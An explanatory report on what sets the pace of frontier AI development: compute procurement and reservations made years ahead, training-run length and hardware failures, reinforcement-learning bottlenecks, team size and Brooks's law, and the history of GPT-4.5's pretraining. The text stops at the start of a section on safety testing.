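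Some of the rented chips are also fairly old. robonomics assumes that Colossus 1 contains about 150,000 H100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. If the H100 follows the median in Epoch AI's analysis, developers would stop using it for the largest training runs around the time Anthropic began using Colossus 1. The H100 remains useful for running finished models, and Anthropic said in May that the new capacity would improve its service for Claude subscribers. That capacity may also have allowed the company to use newer chips elsewhere for training.

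### Reserving capacity years ahead

Renting from SpaceXAI covers only part of the computing power Anthropic expects to need. The company has also agreed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

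Much of this capacity does not exist yet. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune, mentions $125 billion to $150 billion in reservations for capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031. If that is correct, Anthropic will wait roughly two to five years, about as long as Epoch AI estimated for very large data centres and new chip factories.

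Anthropic is also changing what it orders. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has other companies house them in dedicated data centres. IBTimes UK notes that this separates its commitments for buildings from those for hardware. In principle, Anthropic could reserve a site and its power supply early and choose the chips closer to opening.

These contracts are evidence against Epoch AI's assumption that investors will wait for the results of each stage. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic has committed to spend several times that amount. In the September draft, when the total was $518 billion, it said that about 80 percent could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. With guarantees like these, suppliers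 can begin several stages of construction before anyone knows what the earlier stages will earn.

Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments adds up payments that continue until 2045, whereas Epoch AI's trillion-dollar projection was for the value of the hardware that one company would have at a given time. Some of Anthropic's money pays for services and for leases on equipment that will wear out before 2045, and the total may include SpaceXAI capacity that Anthropic can give up. The contracts make a five-year delay look too long, because they weaken the assumption that produced it. But they don't show that anyone will have a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, and the lead times for power and chip factories still apply.

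A developer that reserves capacity this far ahead also has to predict when it will need that capacity. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) explains that if the data centres are late, Anthropic can't serve its customers and loses revenue. If they are on time but demand is weaker than expected, it will be paying for idle computers, much as xAI was before it found a tenant for Colossus 1.

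## Why do training runs last for months?

A developer that has secured its chips can estimate the length of a training run from four numbers:

duration = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Pretraining needs about six operations (additions or multiplications) per token for every parameter the model uses, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into this arithmetic. It is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for results from other chips.

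### Two runs compared

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token, which makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Each chip did 385 trillion useful operations per second, or 39 percent of its peak. At that speed, 2,048 chips need 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days.

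DeepSeek's published total of 2.664 million GPU-hours also works out at 54 days, but this is weak confirmation. The total is exactly the company's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated it from the training speed instead of logging it. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to broken hardware.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the start-up Reflection AI, describes a more recent run in more detail. Beam is an open mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters.

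| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Total operations | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 6,144 GB300s |
| Peak speed per chip, operations per second | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Average utilisation | 39% | 18% |
| Length according to the formula | 54 days | 15.5 days |
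| Published length | 54 days | 21.9 days |

Beam's run took 21.9 days, about six days longer than the formula predicts. Reflection reports that 77 percent of that time, or about 16.9 days, went into steps that contributed to the final model. The company used the cluster for other purposes for another 1.7 days and lost the remaining 3.3 days to failures, restarts and repeated work. The productive time alone is still more than a day longer than the formula predicts, probably because the published figures are rounded and count slightly different things.

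The two models needed similar amounts of arithmetic, but Reflection used three times as many chips as DeepSeek. Each of Reflection's GB300s had more than twice the peak speed of DeepSeek's H800s but did only slightly more useful work per second, 405 trillion operations compared with 385 trillion. This is partly because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but requires care to keep accurate, while Reflection mainly used 16-bit numbers. Beam's run was therefore shorter mostly because it used more chips, rather than because the chips were newer.

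Engineers can often raise utilisation, but they have to find out what is limiting it. At Reflection, the standard software for one small, frequently repeated calculation took up so much of each chip that it delayed communication with other chips. Replacing it shortened every training step by 10 percent. Utilisation can also be low on older chips and smaller clusters. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21 percent for a smaller model trained on up to 512 A100s, which are two generations older than the GB300.

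Adding chips can't shorten training to a day, as the formula seems to imply it could, because training steps have to happen in order. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. If its batch size stayed constant, Beam's pretraining took about 473,000 steps of roughly three seconds each. More chips can shorten a step, but only until communication between them takes up most of the time. Even on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, some chips sat idle for about two of the 20 seconds in each step while they waited for others. A developer can instead process more text in each step and take fewer steps, but the model may then learn less from the same text. The K2 Team halved its batch size for this reason.

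Developers also choose the total number of operations. With twice as many chips, a developer can finish the planned model in about half the time, or spend the same amount of time training a larger model or training the same model on more text. So the formula explains how long a particular run takes, but not why the developer planned a run of that length.

### The longest useful run

A longer run gives the model more training, but it also commits the developer to older technology. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out when the disadvantage outweighs the benefit, assuming that a developer wants to finish by a fixed date and must decide when to start.

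Suppose that better hardware and algorithms together increase what a dollar of computing achieves at a continuous rate g. A developer that starts at time S and finishes at time T locks in the technology available at S and uses it for the whole run. The result is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The result is greatest where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

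e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run is therefore 1/g, whatever the deadline. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. On these estimates, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year, so the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

At those rates, technology improves by about 12 percent a month. If a developer plans to train for twelve months, starting one month later removes a twelfth of the training time, about 8 percent, so the delay is worthwhile. In a four-month run, the same delay would remove a quarter of the time, so the developer should start at once.

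The answer depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a guess by Amodei of about fourfold progress a year, and a study that found about threefold. The next table adds the low and high ends of Epoch AI's current range and keeps hardware progress at 1.35-fold throughout.

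| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 12.1 months |
| 2.8-fold | Halving every eight months | 9.0 months |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 8.6 months |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 7.1 months |
| 6-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 5.7 months |

A developer loses little by training for somewhat less time than the limit. With Epoch AI's central rates, a six-month run achieves about 94 percent as much as an 8.6-month run that ends on the same date, and the cluster is free for other work before the shorter run starts. A three-month run achieves about two-thirds as much as the 8.6-month run. A company that wants to release its model soon, or needs its chips for something else, therefore has good reason to train for much less than 8.6 months.

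Training runs have nevertheless been getting longer. In an analysis of 38 models, Epoch AI found that the largest language-model runs have lengthened by about 40 percent a year since 2020. If the trend continues, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in the amount of computation used for training since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

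If runs are to reach nine months in 2027, the largest should already last around seven. None of the recent runs with published dates comes close, but all of those were by smaller developers. The frontier companies haven't said how long theirs take. An Epoch AI researcher has also given a slower projection, in which runs would reach nine months only at the end of the 2020s. It is based on runs of notable models of all kinds, which have lengthened by about 30 percent a year over the past decade.

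### Do developers plan their runs this way?

The researcher was replying to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique from a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch AI. Its author accepts that limits of this size are plausible but is more than 95 percent confident that the model doesn't describe how developers have chosen the length of their runs.

New chips appear every one or two years, rather than improving a little every day as they do in the model. Most runs are short enough that the developer could start later without getting access to a better chip. Developers also don't seem to wait for the newest hardware. In a dataset of 95 runs, the average chip was about 2.5 years old and cost roughly twice as much per operation as the best available. If developers faced the trade-off that Sevilla and colleagues describe, longer runs should have used less efficient hardware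 than shorter ones from the same year, but the data show no such pattern.

These are good objections to the model as a description of behaviour, but they barely change the limit on run length. Hardware progress contributes only 0.30 of the 1.40 total in Epoch AI's calculation, and ignoring it completely increases the longest useful run from 8.6 months to 10.9. An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress would change the limit more, as would a way to adopt new algorithms partway through a run.

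Another objection is that a developer doesn't have to keep the same chips throughout a run. Sevilla and colleagues originally found that growing budgets cut the limit from 1.2 years to 6.5 months, because a developer that waited would have more money to spend. But a developer that can add chips during the run can start now and still benefit from next year's budget. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis in May 2026 and got a limit of 10.2 months. The limit is still below 1.2 years because the new chips have to use the recipe chosen at the start, so there is still some benefit to waiting for a better recipe.

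That calculation uses rates from 2022, when the estimate for algorithmic progress was only 1.7-fold a year. With Epoch AI's newer rates for algorithms and hardware, and the old rate of investment growth, the same equation gives about 6.6 months. The 8.6-month figure leaves out growing budgets on the grounds that developers can add chips later, so it may be a couple of months too long.

The Epoch AI researcher still expects training runs to last no more than about a year while technology improves at its recent pace, but he acknowledges that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and customers they could lose by releasing it late. Because the penalty for a shorter run is small, these commercial considerations can easily determine how long a run lasts.

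### How often does the hardware fail?

During pretraining, every chip regularly needs results from the others, so a single failure can stop the whole run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, a hardware failure occurred about every 2.78 hours. That is about 466 interruptions over the 54 days the paper gives for the run. Other accounts give 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours, so the higher number may include planned stops.

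Llama 3's training probably lasted longer than 54 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version, which would take 78 days on 16,384 GPUs.

Llama 3's training run failed once every 2.78 hours on average because it used so many chips. That works out at one failure per chip in more than five years of operation. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 27 minutes. Reflection's pretraining of Beam had a higher rate, with 103 recoveries in about 20 days on 6,144 chips. That is one every 4.7 hours, compared with the 7.4 hours expected at Llama 3's rate per chip. At Beam's rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 17 minutes. Some of Beam's recoveries may have followed software faults, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

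After a failure, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint, and the run has to repeat everything since then. On average, this is half the interval between checkpoints. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save may hold up training. If a save takes time c, the interval is t and failures occur every M on average, the share of time lost is approximately

c/t + t/(2M)

which is smallest when t = √(2cM). Wan and colleagues measured a standard method of saving a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs and found that it blocked training for about 13 seconds. The table assumes that it would take equally long on 100,000.

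| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures, at Llama 3's rate | 2.78 hours | 27 minutes |
| Best interval between checkpoints | 8.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 5% | 13% |

These losses don't include the time needed to find the fault and restart, and they would be larger if the developer didn't choose the best interval between checkpoints. Some systems have saved only every 30 minutes. On 100,000 GPUs, if failures are random, two out of three attempts to reach the next checkpoint would fail.

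### How developers recover faster

ByteDance built a system called ByteRobust that uses idle network capacity to copy each checkpoint into the memory of other machines in the cluster, so engineers don't have to fetch it from remote storage. Each save pauses training for about 0.02 seconds, and the system can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent.

Engineers must then find the faulty machine. Most failures produce an error message, but in more than a tenth of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded, the job stopped making progress, slowed down or began producing invalid numbers. A stalled job may write nothing to its logs until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. Chips can also make arithmetic errors without reporting them. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible.

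ByteRobust saves time by removing suspect machines before looking for the exact cause of a fault. Once it narrows the fault down to a group of machines that work closely together, it removes the whole group, typically eight machines, even though only one or two are likely to be broken. Spare machines that have already passed their checks take over. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares are enough in about 99 percent of cases.

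With this system, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training. At that level, failures and restarts took up less than three days of the three months. Incidents involving invalid numbers remained difficult, taking more than an hour on average to resolve.

Some interruptions are deliberate. About 17 percent of the incidents across ByteDance's training jobs were manual restarts to change the code or data. ByteRobust reduced the wait for these changes from almost 13 minutes to about one minute on 16,384 GPUs. The shorter wait made it practical to improve the software throughout a run, and ByteDance increased utilisation by 25 percent in one long job and 58 percent in another. Gains that large can save far more time than the restarts take.

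Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how quickly a team can increase productive time from a lower starting level. For the last fifth of the steps, the company relaunched the run with all the fixes it had accumulated, including better hardware checks and a different checkpoint interval, and productive time rose from 73 to 92 percent. At 92 percent from the beginning, pretraining would have taken about 18 days instead of 22.

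The company also used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job. The other eight ran less important work until the company needed them as replacements. This traded computing power for reliability, since the main job could have been about an eighth larger with all 72 GPUs.

Even so, Beam's restarts were slow. Training took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume, and the run then needed another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before regaining its speed. At the median downtime, 103 recoveries would add up to only about 17 hours, so most of the 3.3 lost days probably came from repeated steps and a few much longer stops.

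A run on 100,000 chips that failed at least every 27 minutes and recovered this slowly would almost never reach full speed. OpenAI trained Astra on a cluster of that size, so it must have recovered from failures faster, kept most of them from stopping the whole system, or divided the chips among several jobs.

### Why reinforcement learning takes weeks

The formula works less well for reinforcement learning because the chips spend much of their time on things other than training. Each update has to wait for scored attempts, and the next attempts should come from the updated model, so the attempts can't all run at once.

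A language model also produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for the model on its original type of network. At that speed, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 25 minutes. More chips would allow more attempts at the same time, but wouldn't make a single attempt much faster. Better connections between chips would, and the same calculation for a newer NVIDIA system gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. That would cut the 25 minutes to less than a minute and a half, although nobody had tested this in practice.

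Many tasks involve further waiting. A model learning to program needs an isolated environment with the right software, and it has to wait while its commands and tests run. Reflection spread these environments over more than 20 clusters in four regions because no single cluster could create them fast enough. For some tasks, a separate judge model also reviewed attempts that had passed the automatic checks, and could overturn the result, before training could use them.

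Reflection ran up to 110,000 attempts at once and completed more than 100 million in about four weeks. If it ran the maximum number throughout, the average attempt lasted around 45 minutes. The true average is probably somewhat lower, but a round of attempts still takes tens of minutes, far longer than the three-second steps of pretraining.

In the simplest arrangement, training waits until every attempt in a batch has finished, so one slow attempt can leave thousands of chips idle. Reflection used an asynchronous system, which trains on completed attempts while the others continue. Some attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model and may be less useful for improving the current one. Reflection limited this problem by taking only about 12 seconds to send new parameters to the machines that generate attempts.

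For every GPU that updated the model, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generate the attempts the model learned from. Separating generation from updating makes failures easier to handle, because the system can replace a broken server that generates attempts without stopping the rest. One fault that disabled several racks destroyed only about 7 percent of the groups of attempts in a batch. But if a machine that updates the model fails, the job still has to restart from a checkpoint.

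Post-training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took 5,000 GPU-hours by DeepSeek's count, or about two and a half hours on its full cluster, compared with 54 days for pretraining. The figure is low partly because V3 learned reasoning from another DeepSeek model, whose training the company didn't include. In 2026, Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. It lasted longer than Beam's pretraining and took more than twice as many GPU-hours.

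Smaller projects can spend a long time on post-training even when it needs little computing. Post-training *EngGPT2* took about ten days, compared with 23 for pretraining, though it used 4,000 GPU-hours, less than 2 percent of the pretraining total. The team ran it on a small part of the cluster, and utilisation stayed well below 10 percent.

Beam's pretraining, mid-training and main reinforcement learning run took about 54 days in total, slightly more than half of it for reinforcement learning. That total excludes other parts of post-training, such as safety training and merging separately trained versions of the model. Training could also have gone on longer, since Beam's test results were still improving as Reflection added more reinforcement learning, and Ai2 found the same with Olmo 3. Developers have to decide how much improvement is worth another week's delay, because there is no clear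 point at which further training stops helping.

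## Why does a larger team not finish sooner?

Hundreds of people at OpenAI worked on GPT-4.5, and it still took nearly two years to release. The main training run began only after about a year, so slow chips can't be the whole explanation. In April 2025 the company published a recorded discussion between Altman and three people who worked on the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency and algorithms. Deciphr AI's machine-made notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quote much of the discussion, and Lockwood has annotated some longer passages.

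### How OpenAI built GPT-4.5

The project began around spring 2023, when OpenAI knew it would soon have a large new cluster. It wanted a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. Smartness has no unit, but by OpenAI's convention each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a step meant a tenfold increase. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, similarly told the journalist Kantrowitz that the model was at the "next order of magnitude".

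The team worked on the project for about a year before training started, so the run started in roughly spring 2024. That fits the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

OpenAI spent part of the first year on several very large de-risking runs. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a company blog post written with the help of AI, explains that the researchers started from GPT-4's configuration, which they trusted, and added new features one at a time. They then checked whether each feature still helped as the model grew, because some changes that improve a small model have no effect on a large one or make it worse. Much of this work has to happen in order, because researchers can't judge a change at the larger size until that run has finished, no matter how many of them there are.

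The researchers judged changes mainly by how well the model predicted text it had never seen. Their favourite test was OpenAI's own codebase, which is not on the internet. If the test had overlapped with the training data, a change that only helped the model memorise would have looked like an improvement.

OpenAI's researchers and systems engineers began designing GPT-4.5 and its computing system together six to nine months before the main training run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* lists the model's shape and the settings of its training algorithm among their joint decisions. Because these choices affect how much memory, network traffic and arithmetic each training step needs, neither group could finish its part first and hand it over. If the network was too slow, for example, the two groups could look for a design that sent less data over it.

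OpenAI also had no single cluster large enough for the run. Tootoonchian said the team had to train across several clusters and change how it managed the model's state, meaning the parameters and other numbers that training keeps updating. The team had to combine many separate pieces of work in a short time.

The team then started the run with known problems unsolved. The speakers said they had to balance repairs against delaying the project "unreasonably". Waiting would also have left some problems undiscovered, because engineers learn new hardware's faults largely by using it. New hardware fails most often early in its life, and failures became much less frequent later in the run.

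Training was also much slower than planned at first. One speaker put the team's initial estimate of the time remaining at "let's say, two years". The estimate fell to something practical as engineers made repairs and improvements, and some changes during the run helped more than they had expected. Staff also watched the run for signs of trouble, and about half of the trends that looked alarming turned out to be harmless.

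### The bug that nobody suspected

The run had a fault that caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. The team was also investigating several other errors that seemed unrelated. When its members voted on the likely cause, the correct answer received the fewest votes.

The cause was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. OpenAI mostly used its own GPU code and relied on PyTorch for minor operations where speed hardly mattered. According to Hamamoto, the engineers first suspected their own code because it was more complicated. Then someone reading the code noticed that OpenAI's run sometimes reached a part of torch.sum that most users never reach. That part accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory. A single fix removed all the errors.

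Weights & Biases describes the result as silent errors in the calculations, while the passage that Lockwood quotes describes crashes. Both could be right, since a bad memory access can cause either.

A short test would probably have missed the fault. If a crash occurs once in a thousand steps on average, 82 percent of 200-step tests will finish without one. Adding engineers would not have made the crashes more frequent, so the team would have had no more evidence to work with. A larger team could have investigated more possible causes at once, but the team's leading theories were wrong. A few more people reading the code might have found the fault earlier, but it is less clear how a few hundred more would have helped.

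### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of the OS/360 operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff need time to learn the project, and the people already doing the work have to teach them. Some tasks can't be divided, and communication takes more time as the team grows.

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to n − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten people form 45 pairs and 320 people form 51,040, so a team 32 times as large has more than 1,100 times as many pairs.

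No company expects all of those pairs to talk. If it divides 320 people into 20 teams of 16, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, 2,590 pairs remain, about a twentieth of the original number. But information between teams now has to pass through the leaders. This works badly when an engineer needs to know about another team's decision that neither leader thought worth mentioning.

Measurements of real projects give a better idea of how much productivity falls as a team grows than counting pairs does. *Big Data = Big Insights* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source software projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 developers. It measured output in eight ways, including the number of changes and the amount of code affected. When a team doubled in size, average output per member fell by 22 to 30 percent, after allowing for differences in how the developers worked together.

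A team twice as large therefore produced between 1.4 and 1.56 times as much in total. The table applies those rates to repeated doublings, starting with a team of ten.

| Team size | Possible pairs | Total output, compared with a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 |
| 20 | 190 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| 40 | 780 | 2.0 to 2.4 times |
| 80 | 3,160 | 2.7 to 3.8 times |
| 160 | 12,720 | 3.8 to 5.9 times |
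| 320 | 51,040 | 5.4 to 9.2 times |

These figures support a milder claim than Brooks's. Larger teams got more done, but much less than their size would suggest. The study compares teams of different sizes and doesn't measure the effect of adding people to a project that is already late, when the time spent training newcomers would matter most.

The decline may also come partly from how open-source projects work. Gote and colleagues counted everyone who contributed code within a 42-week period, so a volunteer who fixed one typo counted as much as a full-time developer. Large projects probably attract more such volunteers, which would lower average productivity without slowing anyone down. Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in productivity. That share rose to nearly half when the analysis included how many colleagues' code each developer edited and how often developers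 changed code that wasn't their own. Teams whose developers changed others' code more often were less productive.

Other researchers have found that output grows in proportion to team size or faster. Gote and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to poorly selected projects and to differences in what the studies measured. *Brooks' versus Linus' Law*, by Schweik, English and colleagues, found that adding programmers made open-source projects more likely to succeed. But a project can succeed without finishing quickly, and successful projects may simply attract more programmers.

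If the rates in the table applied to GPT-4.5, and people could have divided all of the first year's work among themselves, doubling the staff would have shortened that year to about eight or nine months. The model would then have come out three to four months sooner, assuming the second year stayed the same. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the de-risking runs would still have taken time.

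### Shared code and shared chips

Training teams coordinate partly through shared code, which reduces the need for conversation. If 320 people work from the same codebase, each has to keep up with that codebase instead of 319 colleagues, but a mistake in it can affect everyone.

Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) show how much checking code changes can require. Argonne maintains its own version of torchtitan, a public program for training models, to run on its own hardware. Its staff brought in changes from the public version 46 times in seven weeks. Any of those changes could have altered the random numbers used in training and made results impossible to reproduce. Each time, the team ran 50 training steps and compared the error, the size of the parameter adjustments and the peak memory use with earlier values. If any of these differed at all, someone had to find the change responsible.

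An automatic test like this takes much less effort than a meeting, and that effort hardly depends on the number of people. Brooks's argument about communication therefore applies less strongly to work that software can check than to decisions such as the joint design of GPT-4.5, where the engineers could not use a test to find out in advance what the researchers would want.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, says his team had between 100 and 600 GPUs in use at any time for Tülu 3, a set of post-training methods and models. About 80 percent of the team's experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, ran on 8 or 32 GPUs, and finished within a day. Another 19 percent used a 70-billion-parameter model and took two to three days. Only a handful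 used the largest model, which needed 256 GPUs for several days.

With 600 GPUs, the team could run about 18 of the 32-GPU experiments at once. Twice as many researchers would have had twice as many ideas to test on the same chips. Lambert says computing power is the biggest bottleneck in such projects, followed by a shortage of people willing to keep working on data experiments. He thinks extra people can often speed up a project by exploring more approaches, but says it is difficult to combine their results and check them against many different tests.

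### Does novelty take the time?

In the April 2025 discussion, Paino estimated that five to ten people could now retrain a model at the level of GPT-4. Hundreds had worked on GPT-4.5, which suggests that most of the effort goes into working out how to do something for the first time.

But much of the difference has other causes. The small team would inherit software and equipment that hundreds of colleagues had built and repaired. It would also have an easier task. If GPT-4 needs about a tenth as much computation as GPT-4.5, the newer cluster could finish the run in roughly a tenth of the time, or the team could use a tenth of the chips and have far fewer failures. Paino was also estimating only how many people the work would need, not how many months it would take.

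Tülu 3 is a better comparison because the model size stays the same. More than 20 people worked on the project, which lasted from mid-July to 21 November 2024. Lambert thinks two to four engineers could apply the same methods now that they are public. Both groups would start with the same models from Meta, so the original team needed more people mainly because it had to find the methods. It evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, and a team that already had the methods could skip most of them. As a rule of thumb, Lambert estimates that new work takes ten times the resources of repeating something well documented.

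Starting and finishing the project also took time. Lambert thinks the team would have needed about one month less if it had already been working on post-training all year. Most of the four months still went into the research.

Small teams that work quickly tend to borrow a lot from others, as Arcee's thirteen people did for Trinity Large, so their speed doesn't show that thirteen people could have built GPT-4.5.

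### How much exploration comes first?

Company spending gives some idea of how much exploration goes into a finished model. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. When the Chinese companies went public, they disclosed how much they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated what share of that spending went to training the models each company released.

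| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If novelty makes development expensive, companies that follow the leaders should be able to spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would be one way to avoid some exploration. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

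MiniMax's higher share is also uncertain. About 40 percent of its estimated spending on final training went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the Hailuo models from the final runs, but keeping their research costs in the total, lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

Hugging Face spent 63 percent of SmolLM3's GPU-hours on the main run. This fits the idea that a developer further from the frontier needs less exploration. But the SmolLM3 figure covers a single project, while the company figures also include research that may never lead to a product.

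These shares measure money rather than time. A company can run many experiments at once, so spending ten times as much on exploration doesn't mean exploring for ten times as long. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the cost. The year of preparation before GPT-4.5's main run is more direct evidence about time.

The cases suggest that novelty is a major cause of long development times, and Tülu 3 is the clearest example. Headcount may still matter. GPT-4.5 took almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to the people who built it, and a smaller team might have taken longer or failed.

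### How companies divide the work

If decisions are harder to divide than tasks, a company should let some teams grow and keep others small. Lambert gives roughly this advice, based partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies. He thinks the group that makes the final choices about architecture and data can't grow much, because those choices have to fit together in one model. Teams that collect data, write evaluations or connect the model to products can grow easily, since most of their work doesn't depend on the details of the design.

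A company does only a few large pretraining runs a year, and an improvement that isn't ready for one has to wait for the next, while post-training teams can add improvements almost continuously. Adding people to a pretraining team therefore helps most well before a run starts.

Post-training has become easier to divide, because developers can train separate specialist models and then merge them, as the K2 Team did. Interconnects calls this "organizationally scalable", because each group can work on its own specialist without waiting for the others. Training specialists separately also avoids some of the conflicts between abilities when one training run has to improve several at once. Developers still have to merge the specialists afterwards, so the teams still depend on each other at the end of the process.

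Lambert criticizes managers who give every team a claim on the final model. If several directors each insist on including their own group's contribution, the release has to wait for all of them, and some may make the model worse. He also warns against ordering a team to follow a technical plan that experiments don't support. He thinks the people training the models should report what works, and leaders should move resources in response.

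But he doesn't want companies to separate engineers too strictly from researchers. Engineers have to build tools for the next model before its design is final, so they need to know what the researchers are considering. Once a company is too large to put everyone in one room, it has to decide which groups need that contact.

### Delays with known and unknown causes

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI originally wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion before its release, was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours without explaining why. The model cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. This was an awkward result for such a long project, and could suggest that something had gone badly wrong.

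OpenAI's own staff have confirmed that hardware failed often, training was slow at the start, using several clusters was difficult, and torch.sum had a fault. There is little reason to doubt these first-hand accounts, but they don't show how much of the two years each problem took up. Much of that time was planned preparation, so the project wasn't necessarily late.

Another explanation is that the method was reaching its limits. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) pointed to enormous costs, a shortage of good data and diminishing returns from ever-larger pretraining. OpenAI's researchers partly agreed about the data, saying that some kinds of data had replaced computing power as their main limit. Scarce data could explain why the model disappointed some users and OpenAI began looking for other ways to improve its models. It doesn't by itself explain a delay, since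 a developer can finish training on time and still be unhappy with the result.

GPT-5 is hard to call late or early because OpenAI changed what it was building. According to Epoch AI, each new whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. A release date predicted from the time needed for another huge pretraining run would not have applied to GPT-5.

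For other companies, organisational explanations come mostly from outsiders. Lambert thinks Google took longer than its main rivals to learn how to run its training teams, and he mentions its reorganisations and the confused launch of Bard, its early chatbot. He suspects from the long gaps between Meta's releases that it was still working out how to use its staff well. His opinion deserves some weight because he has spoken privately to people at frontier companies, but neither Google nor Meta has confirmed it. A long gap could also result from a failed training run, a shortage of chips or a decision not to release a weak model, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

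## How much time do testing, security work and deliberate pauses add?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted or postponed training to improve their safeguards, and Anthropic kept one model from the general public for about four months. Outside testing usually takes much less time, often about a week.

### What developers test, and when

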